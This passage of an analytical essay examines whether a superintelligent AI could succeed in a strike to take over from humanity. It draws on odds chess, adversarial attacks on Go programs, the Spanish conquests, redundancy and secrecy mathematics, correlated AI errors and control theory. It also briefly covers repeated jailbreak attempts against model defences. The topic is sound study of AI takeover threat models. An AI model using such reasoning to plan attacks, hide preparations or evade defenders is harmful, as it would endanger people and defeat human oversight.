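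Lee's second argument holds up better. Someone who doesn't want to lose to a chess program can run another copy and play its moves, and humans facing a rogue AI could likewise take advice from other AIs. He expects rival labs to be only months apart, so the best AI would have to beat humans advised by the second best. If 300 million hostile copies face 300 million equally good copies on the human side, they cancel out, and the side with the armies and factories has the advantage. Karnofsky avoids this objection by assuming from the start that the AIs coordinate against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that humans won't know how to keep any of these systems on their side. Kraus replies that doing so may be easier than they think, and that it need not work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion. Here the size of the attacker's advantage depends on how well people have aligned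 their other AIs, which has little to do with how intelligent the attacker is.

### Chess without a rook

Chess can be used to measure how many pieces a difference in skill can make up for, because a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces. The blogger titotal, a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100, tried this against the chess engine Stockfish 14 and reported the results in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (Masters are rated around 2200 and grandmasters around 2500 or more.) When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by playing safely and exchanging pieces at every chance. When it started without its two bishops, the score was about even. When it was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before managing a draw, and took another 30 to get a win.

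titotal concluded that some imbalance in resources will always be too great, however intelligent the weaker side is. That must be true at the extreme, since nobody wins with only a king. But the experiment made skill look weaker than it is. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that only a poor player would fall into.

Volunteers have since built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, especially for playing at odds. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that creating and maintaining tension matters more in these games than finding the objectively best move, and the program may even sacrifice a couple of extra pawns to do so. In March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara still beat it 7–3 when it started without a knight, by sticking to simple principles. By mid-2025 it was beating Hikaru Nakamura, one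 of the world's best fast players, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers.

The table lists Leela's points first, and each player gets half a point for a draw. In blitz, each player has about three minutes for the game, plus a second or two per move in most of these matches. In classical chess, each player has an hour or more.

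| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Blitz | 44.5–14.5 |
| A queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14–20 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | Classical | 22–9 |

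Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which Leela played masters who had an extra rook and plenty of time. Most experts had assumed that a master with those advantages would beat any machine, but Leela won 18 of the 31 games and lost five. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on the usual measure of move accuracy, and players who scored 90 to 92% lost. Leela kept the board so complicated that the human eventually overlooked something.

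This is good evidence for the margin reply. Leela did not need to predict which mistake a player would make or when. It relied on people's general tendency to make mistakes in complicated positions, which was worth more than a rook against most opponents. A superintelligence could rely on the same tendency in people who are frightened and short of time.

Leela's human opponents did much better when they had more time. Kaufman puts the gap between Leela's blitz and classical results at rook odds at about 600 rating points, enough for the stronger of two ordinary players to score about 97%. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* adds further evidence, reporting that Benjamin, an American grandmaster, won two games, lost one and drew five. A strike would be more like blitz for its targets, because they would have little time to respond. The months or years of preparation before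 it would be more like classical chess, but only if people noticed the preparation.

None of these results comes close to the simple model's 99.9%. Leela lost about one game in six at Jerusalem, and an attacker with only one attempt can't make up for a loss in the next round. Leela's developers could also learn from the over one million games that the odds programs had played by December 2025. Human players learn too. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed to beat the program when it gave up a queen for a knight. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day but later won the prize.

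In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player of Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a head start of two stones. He lost the first game badly and won the other two. The head start was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, and he protected it by keeping the open space on the board as small as possible early on. For the deciding game, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) put his chance of winning at 99% from the opening position, and he again avoided fighting.

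Observers had thought that even one win would be a good result for him. The rules helped him, since he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Still, his play shows that a side with more resources and less skill should keep the game simple and leave its cleverer opponent as few options as possible.

Go programs calculate figures like 99% by assuming that both sides play equally well from then on, and 99% may be quite right under that assumption. But Shin isn't as good as KataGo, and he lost the first game with the same two-stone start. An attacker's own estimate of 99% could be misleading for a similar reason, like the 60% estimate of the fugitive with a wrong model.

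### A weakness that winning didn't reveal

KataGo also provides the best evidence that a player with a huge advantage in skill can still have an exploitable weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo, which it did by playing strangely. The program got KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the program's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo misjudged the danger and lost the whole ring, which an amateur could easily have saved.

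This program won 97% of its games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. A version of the attack could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trick to its training, which stopped the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how far such defences go in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They retrained the old attacker against a version of KataGo that never lost to it, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. They also ran a nine-round arms race in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained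 one won 81% of its games against it when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Deeper search made the defender harder to beat. The ring attack also worked when they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind today's language models.

The defences helped somewhat. The best ring attack won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that searched very deeply, well below the original rate. In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers switched it to stronger transformer networks. Nobody has shown that this removed the weakness, and the result from Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect it did.

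The formula for the margin has no place for a hole like this. Before 2022, anyone who estimated KataGo's advantage from its results would have found an enormous $m$ and a small $\sigma$, and would have been right about every opponent except one that knew the trick. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that the defenders have an answer the attacker has overlooked, one that works however strong the attacker is. Then

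$$P(\text{win}) = (1-q)\,\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $q$ at 5%, the chance of winning can never exceed 95%, and a larger margin can't help.

Nobody knows how large $q$ would be for a superintelligence. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo has its weakness because it learned by playing itself and so rarely met an opponent who played differently. A superintelligence that learned from all of human history would have seen much more variety, and it might work out the danger for itself, as amateur Go players can. The researchers could also practise for as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that did not change. People under sudden attack could not do this, although they might find weaknesses beforehand by studying AIs of the same kind in the laboratory.

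The same evidence can also favour the attacker. Human defences surely have holes that nobody has noticed, and a superintelligence would be good at looking for them. But a plan that depends on one particular hole isn't robust in the sense of having a large margin, because it fails if someone has already closed that hole.

### Cortés and Pizarro

People who think a small, more capable force could take over the world often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec Empire, with millions of subjects, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Critics usually object that much of the Spanish success was due to local allies and disease.

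The objection is largely right about Cortés. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove him out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. His expedition's own advantage had not been enough, and he survived because the Tlaxcalans, long-standing enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. That autumn smallpox reached the capital and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. When Cortés came back in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies (well over 100,000 on some estimates), and the siege still took nearly three months.

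Pizarro's attack at Cajamarca was much more like a strike. He invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in an enclosed square, and Atahualpa came with perhaps 5,000 or more attendants. Pizarro's hidden soldiers charged, killed many of the attendants and captured Atahualpa without losing a man, while an army of tens of thousands waited outside the town. Steel, horses and surprise gave the Spaniards an overwhelming local advantage, and neither allies nor disease played a part in the fighting. The Spaniards were outnumbered about 30 to one in the square, which under Lanchester's square law would have required a 900-fold advantage in individual effectiveness. But the linear law fits better here, because most of the attendants were unarmed and only the people at the edge of a crowd can reach the enemy.

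But disease and division had already weakened the Incas. An epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have killed the previous emperor and set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. Many on the losing side then helped the Spaniards, as did peoples the Incas had conquered. The conquest also took much longer than one afternoon. In 1536 a huge Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

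An AI could recruit allies too, as Karnofsky expects, but it would then have to judge who hates whom and who will change sides. A large advantage was supposed to make such predictions about particular people unnecessary. Disease helped the Spaniards by luck, since they neither planned nor understood it. In tropical Africa, by contrast, fevers helped keep European armies out of most of the interior for centuries.

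Cortés and Pizarro are also famous because they won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four of them reached Mexico.

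## Do many parallel attacks make success nearly certain?

An attacker with no single plan that offers an overwhelming margin might try many plans at once. If only one has to work, the attacker doesn't need to predict which one will.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a story about Sable, an invented AI that escapes its makers' control and ends up destroying humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that Sable has plenty of choices, and that they picked the story's path more or less at random from many that end the same way. This is a more modest claim than the one a reader might take from the story, that Sable runs so many plans that it hardly matters which of them works.

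That could mean that many possible histories end in the same disaster, or that a single attacker can run many plans at once in the one history that actually happens. The two claims require very different probability calculations.

Yudkowsky and Soares list some other ways the story could begin. Someone might find a way to give AIs much better long-term memory, progress might stall for years until researchers find a better algorithm, or AIs might spread through the economy without any dramatic event until they could cut humans out by working together. Only one history will happen, so the overall chance of disaster is an average across the possible histories. If disaster has a 50% chance in each of ten equally likely histories, its overall chance is 50%, and adding ten more such histories would leave it at 50%. That chance is high only if disaster is likely in nearly every history, including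 those nobody has written down. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is, but they base this on the arguments in the first part of their book, not on the story.

Each additional plan that a single attacker carries out in the same history raises its overall chance of success. But an AI that has ten plans and uses only one gets only that plan's chance of success, unless it can fall back on the others after a failure.

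Participants in an online discussion of takeover scenarios disagreed about whether an AI could run many plans at once. One argued that humans need a simple strategy that everyone can coordinate around, such as landing an army in northern France, while an AI could follow a thousand plans at the same time. As evidence, he said that chess programs seem to switch constantly from one attack to another. Another replied that agents built on language models are particularly weak at planning, so the first AIs able to threaten humanity might plan worse than people do. A third expected a strong AI to have a separate plan for each country, with many smaller plans inside it, and to sometimes sacrifice one plan to help another.

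Chess is poor evidence here, because a chess program considers many lines but plays one move at a time on one board. Still, large organisations already run thousands of projects at once, and Karnofsky's 300 million copies could presumably do the same. The reply about weak planning is fair for early AIs but hardly applies to a superintelligence. So an attacker probably wouldn't run out of attention. But if it sometimes has to sacrifice one plan to help another, the plans are not independent, and the case for redundancy depends heavily on independence.

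### Ten attempts at even odds

Suppose an attacker makes $n$ attempts, each with a chance $p$ of success, and one success is enough. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{win}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If ten independent attempts each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. With poorer plans, reaching 99% takes 21 attempts at 20% each or 90 at 5% each. The attacker therefore needs much less prediction, because it never has to know which attempt will succeed.

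However, the 50% is itself an estimate. Suppose the attacker has no idea how often attempts of this kind work, so that the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100% with equal probability. A single attempt still has a 50% chance overall. But if the true rate is close to zero, all ten attempts will probably fail, and averaging over the possible rates gives

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Ten attempts now give the attacker a 91% chance of success, and reaching 99.9% would take 999. The attempts tend to fail together because the attacker was wrong about all of them in the same way, even though nothing connects them physically in this example.

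A surprise can also defeat every attempt directly. If this happens with probability $c$, then

$$P(\text{win}) = (1-c)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

With $c$ at 10%, the total can't exceed 90%, however many attempts the attacker adds. Ten attempts already reach 89.9%, so a million more would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. A larger margin has the same kind of limit.

### When every target has to fall

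If every target must fall, attacking more targets lowers the chance of success rather than adding redundancy. With 100 independent targets and a 99% chance of success at each, the attacker takes all of them only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance overall, it would need about a 99.9% chance at each.

The attacker can restore redundancy by making several attempts on each target, as nuclear planners did when they assigned two warheads to a missile silo. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others. With one attempt per target, the chance of taking all 100 targets is about 1 in 38,000. With two it is 37%, with three 90%, and with four 99%, though four per target requires 400 attempts in total.

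If a method works on all the targets or on none, perhaps because they share a weakness, a 99% chance of success at each target is also a 99% chance overall. The attacker therefore wants success on one target to go with success on the others, while its repeated attempts on any one target fail independently. It can't easily have both, because a single unforeseen fact can defeat a shared method everywhere.

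Having a separate plan for each country provides redundancy if control of one country would give the AI a secure base from which to win. With a hundred countries, it would then have a hundred chances. But if any free country could still defeat the AI, it has to take all of them.

### More attempts, more chances of discovery

Every plan needs preparation, and somebody may notice. Suppose each attempt carries an independent chance $a$ of alerting the defenders in time to stop everything. Then

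$$P(\text{win}) = \left[1-(1-p)^n\right](1-a)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 50% chance of working and a 2% chance of exposure, ten attempts succeed about 82% of the time and fifty only 36%. The best number is five, which succeeds 88% of the time. If the chance of working drops to 10%, even the best number of attempts, 17, succeeds only 59% of the time.

The table shows how the same number of attempts performs under each assumption. A single attempt has, on average, a 50% chance of success before any shared surprise or exposure.

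| Attempts | Independent | 10% chance of a shared surprise | True success rate unknown | 2% chance of exposure per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | 97% | 87% | 83% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 98% | 36% |

A surprise that affects every attempt limits how much extra attempts can help, and the risk of exposure makes them harmful after a certain point. The chance that all 400 attempts against the 100 targets would go unnoticed is only about 1 in 3,200.

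The exposure figures assume that one alert stops every attempt. This is pessimistic for the attacker, because real defenders often ignore warnings, argue about them or react too late. An attacker could also use some attempts as decoys. But people who discover one plot usually start looking for others, so exposing one attempt may cause others to fail too.

The 2% is invented, too, and the result is sensitive to it. If the chance of exposure is only 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes ten attempts at even odds succeeds 98.9% of the time. Better secrecy therefore helps this attacker far more than extra plans do. But to keep a plan secret, the attacker must predict what people will notice and what they will do about it, and redundancy was supposed to make that kind of prediction unnecessary.

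### What engineers learned about backups

Reliability engineers have dealt with failures that share a cause for half a century. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a Norwegian teaching text, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with leading the work and trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

The simplest model uses a number that engineers call the beta factor. It assumes that a fixed share $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that take out all the components together. If a component fails with probability $Q$, two redundant components both fail with probability of about

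$$\beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^2.$$

Suppose a pump fails one time in 100 when operators need it, and $\beta$ is 10%. Two such pumps would both fail one time in 10,000 if they were independent, but about one time in 925 with the beta factor. Adding a third pump would lower the figure to one in a million if all three were independent, but only to about one in 1,000 with the beta factor. After the first backup, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so the engineer should stop buying pumps and work on what they have in common.

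The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 was a shared cause of this sort. It disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators. Having more generators of the same design didn't help, but the one that kept working was cooled by air, so it didn't need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked.

Ma reports in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that common-cause failures remain an important contributor to risk in assessments of American nuclear plants. Analysts there mostly use successors to the beta factor, which allow a shared cause to disable only some of the components. They estimate the parameters from a database of failures that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the nuclear regulator. An attacker planning the first strike of its kind would have no such database. It could list what its plans share, such as a planner, a picture of the world,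 a set of computers and a set of opponents, but it would have to guess how often these would defeat all its plans together.

A backup can even cause the failure. Designers added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as an extra safety measure. In 1966, the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways more guards could reduce security.

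1. Common-mode error: one added element can bring down the rest. An extra guard may turn out to be working for the thieves.
2. Social shirking: each guard does less because the others are there.
3. Overcompensation: people who feel safer take bigger risks.

The first compounds in the same way as the risk of exposure. If each recruit has a 2% chance of being a traitor who can ruin everything, the chance that a group of fifty has no traitors is only 36%.

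Specialists disagreed about how much this matters. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, added guards one by one to a simulated security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to assume guards don't affect one another, and thought the problem arises almost anywhere people have to decide how many workers to put on a critical task. But Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, had little relevance to nuclear security.

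Common-mode error seems the most serious of the three problems for an AI attacker. Copies of an AI that all want the same thing may have no reason to shirk as people do, although any human accomplices might. Overcompensation could affect even a perfectly rational planner. If it believes that nine other plans will cover for a failure, it has less reason to make the tenth one good, which will hurt it if all ten depend on the same mistake.

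### Do AI copies fail independently?

In the book, Sable thinks on 200,000 computer chips at once. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" rather than 200,000 people talking to each other, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by AI in Context, which made a video of the story. Shared memory would make the plans much easier to coordinate, but if one brain learned something false, they would all believe it.

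The video instead has Sable running as many separate copies, which is closer to how current systems work. A new mistake by one copy need not spread to the others, but they all start with the same training and so the same blind spots. Sable also builds versions of itself for narrow purposes, and these might differ more, though the same AI designs them.

An attacker could get more variety by using AIs from different companies, but with today's language models this has so far helped less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when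 they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants, so each applicant has 20 chances at 25% each. If the firms' rankings were independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a poor candidate ought to fail everywhere. Attacks can fail together for a similar reason, since a well-defended target may resist every method.

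Forecasts matter more directly to an attacker than exam questions do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These were fairly old models (the GPT was GPT-4o), but the result suggests that asking three AIs whether a plan will work is not much safer than asking one.

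A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If $k$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 and would make any number of similar models worth at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. In about half of those mistakes, the models had seen a contradiction where most people saw none.

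An attack that needs only one success fails only if every plan fails, and the chance of that can't be calculated from correlations between pairs of plans. Suppose three plans each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent plans would. If all three are fully independent, they all fail together 12.5% of the time. But if the number of failures is always even, they never all fail, and if it is always odd, they all fail 25% of the time. An attacker who checked every pair, found no correlation and assumed full independence could therefore face twice the risk it had calculated.

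In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) showed that this happens in practice. He tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. That figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The rate was higher in two other tests, at 7.9% for programming and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options. Chen attributes these shared failures to some cause that acts on all the models together, which is what the beta factor represents.

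Some of the more pessimistic results in this field have less bearing on attacks because they concern voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Fifteen attackers with different plans wouldn't need to vote, because they could all act and see which plans worked.

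Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's errors would be correlated to the same degree. It would presumably make far fewer errors, and it could deliberately build varied versions of itself. The finding that more accurate models make more similar errors gives some reason to doubt that greater intelligence produces variety on its own, but extending that trend to a superintelligence far beyond these models would be a guess. If people rely on similar AIs to protect them, those AIs may well overlook the same things as the attacker.

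### Where repeated attempts stop helping

Repeated attempts by the same AI are easier to study, because researchers can run one model on one problem thousands of times. Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed such records in *When More Sampling Hurts*. On any one problem, the attempts behave almost exactly like independent tosses of the same coin, but the chance of success differs between problems. The model nearly always succeeds on some problems and nearly never on others. On a few it may have no chance at all, in which case no number of attempts will help.

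Repeated attempts can make at least one success much more likely. In one set of records, a small model from 2024 solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. After 10,000 attempts at each problem, it had solved 98% of them at least once.

Gaining the last few percent of success takes many more attempts, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it usually falls much more slowly, as a power law, because the problems that remain unsolved are mostly the ones with tiny success rates. The attacker with no idea of its true success rate faced the same slow decline. It had to double the number of attempts to halve its chance of failure, whereas one more attempt would have been enough if it had known that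 each had even odds.

The same paper also covers attacks on AI models' defences, in which attackers repeatedly try to get the models to comply with harmful requests. Against most of the models, the attackers' success again rose slowly. It rose much faster against one small model, because none of the requests was close to impossible to get past it. Repetition works well when all the defences are leaky, but poorly when a few are nearly solid.

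Repeated attempts also help newer systems, but only up to a point. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave small models up to 32 attempts at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. One of them, Tmax-9B, solved 55% of one set of tasks on a typical first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. This beat the 73% that a much larger model, GLM-5.2, solved with a single attempt, so repeated attempts made up for a considerable difference in ability. But 16% of the tasks remained unsolved, whereas Tmax-9B would have solved practically all of them within 32 attempts if it had a 55% chance on every attempt at every task. GLM-5.2 reached 92% with the same number of attempts.

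OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar record on 29 game-programming tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026). It solved 11 tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the third attempt would have added about four tasks instead of one. The model solved 10 of the tasks every time and never solved 11 others.

All these tests are easier for the AI than a strike would be. In *Blind Spots*, each attempt starts in a fresh copy of the task, so a failure doesn't affect later attempts, but people who survive a failed attack remember it. An attacker could avoid this by making all its attempts at once, but then it couldn't learn from early failures or stop after the first success, and it would have to hide the preparations for all of them.

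If the need to hide its attacks limits the attacker to about five attempts, it has to choose which five to make, and repetition helps today's models much less with choosing an answer than with producing a right one. Bay and Yearick report that when a small model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, the right answer appeared at least once for 88% of them, but the model's most common answer was right for only 45%. The model often produced the right answer with nothing to indicate that it was right. More attempts didn't help the model choose, and where its most common answer was wrong, they only made that answer more reliably the most common. A program that can check answers closes this gap completely. Such programs exist for much of mathematics and programming, but an attacker would have none for its plans.

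## Can correcting errors during the attack replace foresight?

An attacker that can't check a plan beforehand could still start it, watch what happens and correct whatever goes wrong. A driver, for example, doesn't need to forecast every gust of wind because she can steer back when the car drifts. If a strike worked the same way, the attacker would have to foresee only the next few moments, and the limits on long-range forecasting would matter much less.

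### Balancing a rod

Control engineers usually explain this with an inverted pendulum, a rod with a weight on top that stands on a movable base, much like a broomstick on an open palm. The further the rod leans, the faster it falls. For small angles, the lean grows over a time $t$ by a factor of about $e^{\lambda t}$, where

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{g}{\ell}},$$

$g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and $\ell$ is the length of the rod. With a one-metre rod, the lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds. Small errors grow exponentially here, as they do in a chaotic system, so the arithmetic is similar even though the motion isn't chaotic.

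To balance a rod on your hand open-loop, you would work out all the hand movements in advance and carry them out with your eyes closed. If the rod starts a tenth of a degree away from where the plan assumed, it will be ten degrees off after about 1.7 seconds. Starting it a hundred times more precisely adds only 1.5 seconds. To balance it closed-loop, you watch the rod and move your hand under it whenever it leans. With some practice you can keep the rod upright for minutes, even though you can't tell which way it will be leaning in ten seconds.

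Correcting errors during an attack depends on reacting to them in time. Someone balancing a rod upright might take a fifth of a second to see it lean and respond. In that time, the lean of a one-metre rod nearly doubles, which is manageable, but the lean of a 15-centimetre rod grows fivefold. People can therefore balance a broom but not a pencil, while a fast enough machine can balance either.

### Trading foresight for speed

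Critics of the pinball example generalize from this, arguing that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention are substitutes, so a controller that reacts very fast can get by with poor predictions and weak interventions. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is turbulent and would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems can hold it because they act even faster.

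The trade can be made exact. Suppose a controller measures an error to within $\delta$, its correction takes effect after a delay $\tau$, and it can rescue the system only from errors smaller than $C$. The part of the error that it couldn't see keeps growing during the delay, so it needs

$$\delta e^{\lambda\tau} < C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tau < \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{C}{\delta}.$$

This is the earlier formula for how long a forecast lasts, with $C$ as the largest tolerable error. So a controller still has to predict, but only as far ahead as its reaction time.

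The formula also shows that speed is the best of the three substitutes. Suppose that, at its current speed, a controller must be able to correct errors 10,000 times larger than the smallest it can measure. If it halves its delay, it only needs to correct errors 100 times larger. To gain as much without getting faster, it would need measurements 100 times finer or pushes 100 times stronger.

Speed can even defeat randomness. In 2012, researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. A camera detects the shape the human hand is starting to form, and the robot completes the winning shape a few milliseconds later. Choosing at random keeps an opponent from predicting a move, but it doesn't help against one that can see the move and respond in time. The fugitive at the bridges, who could do no better than 60%, would be safe if he could choose his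 bridge after seeing the pursuer commit to hers.

That is a good argument for feedback, and the predictability objection does not refute it in general. But the argument holds only if the attacker can see the opponent's choice and the opponent has no time left to react.

### When long-range forecasts lose their value

In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) asked how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can adjust along the way. In their model, a decision-maker picks a number in every period, such as how much a firm should produce. She loses more the further her number is from the best one for current conditions. Changing the number also costs money, and one big change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. In every period, she gets new forecasts for all later periods.

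If changing her choice carries no penalty, good short-range forecasts can fully replace long-range ones, because she can wait to forecast each period until it is near. If the penalty is extremely large, she keeps her current choice whatever the forecasts show. In between, her best choice is a weighted average of her previous choice and the conditions she expects in each coming period, with less weight on later periods.

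The weights fall quickly for later periods. Suppose each period matters 95% as much to her as the one before, and changing her choices is so difficult that they follow only about a tenth of the variation in conditions. Under Millner and Heyen's formula, she should still give expected conditions ten periods ahead only about one four-hundredth of the weight she gives present conditions. They concluded that short-range predictability is often much more important than long-range predictability, even when adjustment is difficult and the distant future is very uncertain.

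This counts against the view that long plans must fail because the future is unpredictable. However, the model's environment doesn't react to the decision-maker, and no single mistake can ruin her. Millner and Heyen also set aside one-shot decisions whose results come after a fixed delay, such as planting a crop, which do benefit from forecasts at that range. A strike is more like planting a crop than running a firm. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Millner advises people to remember that "you can always adjust". An attacker could adjust during years of preparation, but much less easily once the strike has begun.

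### How much the attacker has to observe

Feedback can hold an unstable system steady only if observations supply information at least as fast as the instability destroys it. Engineers can calculate this minimum rate with the data-rate theorem.

Suppose a controller knows where a system is to within one metre, and the error grows fivefold at each step. One step later, the controller knows the position only to within five metres. To get back to one metre, it has to learn which fifth of that range the system is in. Picking one of five equally likely options takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In general, an error that grows by a factor of $a$ per step takes $\log_2 a$ bits per step to correct. If the controller can receive only one of four possible reports at each step, its uncertainty grows by at least 25% per step.

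Five reports would just keep up with the growth but leave no capacity to correct new disturbances. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that six are necessary and sufficient when random disturbances keep arriving. If no disturbance is larger than $B$, six reports hold the error to within $6B$, and fifty would hold it to about $1.1B$.

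To predict the system's position after 100 steps to within the same metre, a forecaster would need about 232 extra bits of precision before the start. That means measuring the starting position to about 70 more decimal places, which is physically impossible. The controller also needs 232 bits, but it receives them during the run, about 2.3 at each step.

For an AI with internet access, 2.3 bits per step is very little data, but the bits have to concern the particular error that is growing. A million traffic cameras supply no information about what a submarine captain has just decided. When several errors grow independently, their requirements add up, so correcting a hundred errors that each grow fivefold per step takes 232 bits per step from a hundred different places. Having a source in each of those places is harder than handling that amount of data.

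The theorem also takes its simplest form for linear systems. In nonlinear ones, keeping a system near one point, keeping it within a region and recovering from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, according to the review in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) showed that the necessary data rate also depends on how accurately the system is known. If it's unclear whether errors grow fourfold or sixfold, the controller can't calculate exactly how large a correction to make.

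Information alone isn't enough, either. To correct its errors during an attack, the attacker would need:

1. timely observation, so that it notices an error while the error is still small;
2. action quick enough to take effect before the error grows out of reach;
3. enough power to push the error back;
4. errors that it can reverse.

Kostina and colleagues' controller shows why power and reversibility matter. When an unusually large shock throws the system outside the expected range, the controller stops steering and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again. The error keeps growing during the search, but the controller recovers because the mathematical model has no limit on how hard it can push and no irreversible failures, such as a real rod hitting the floor.

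### Surprise works against feedback

A strike gets most of its advantage from being sudden and simultaneous. Under Lanchester's square law, surprise could turn an impossible fight into an even one. But if everything happens in the same few minutes, the attacker has little time to find and fix failures. A slower attack leaves more time to correct mistakes, but it also lets opponents respond.

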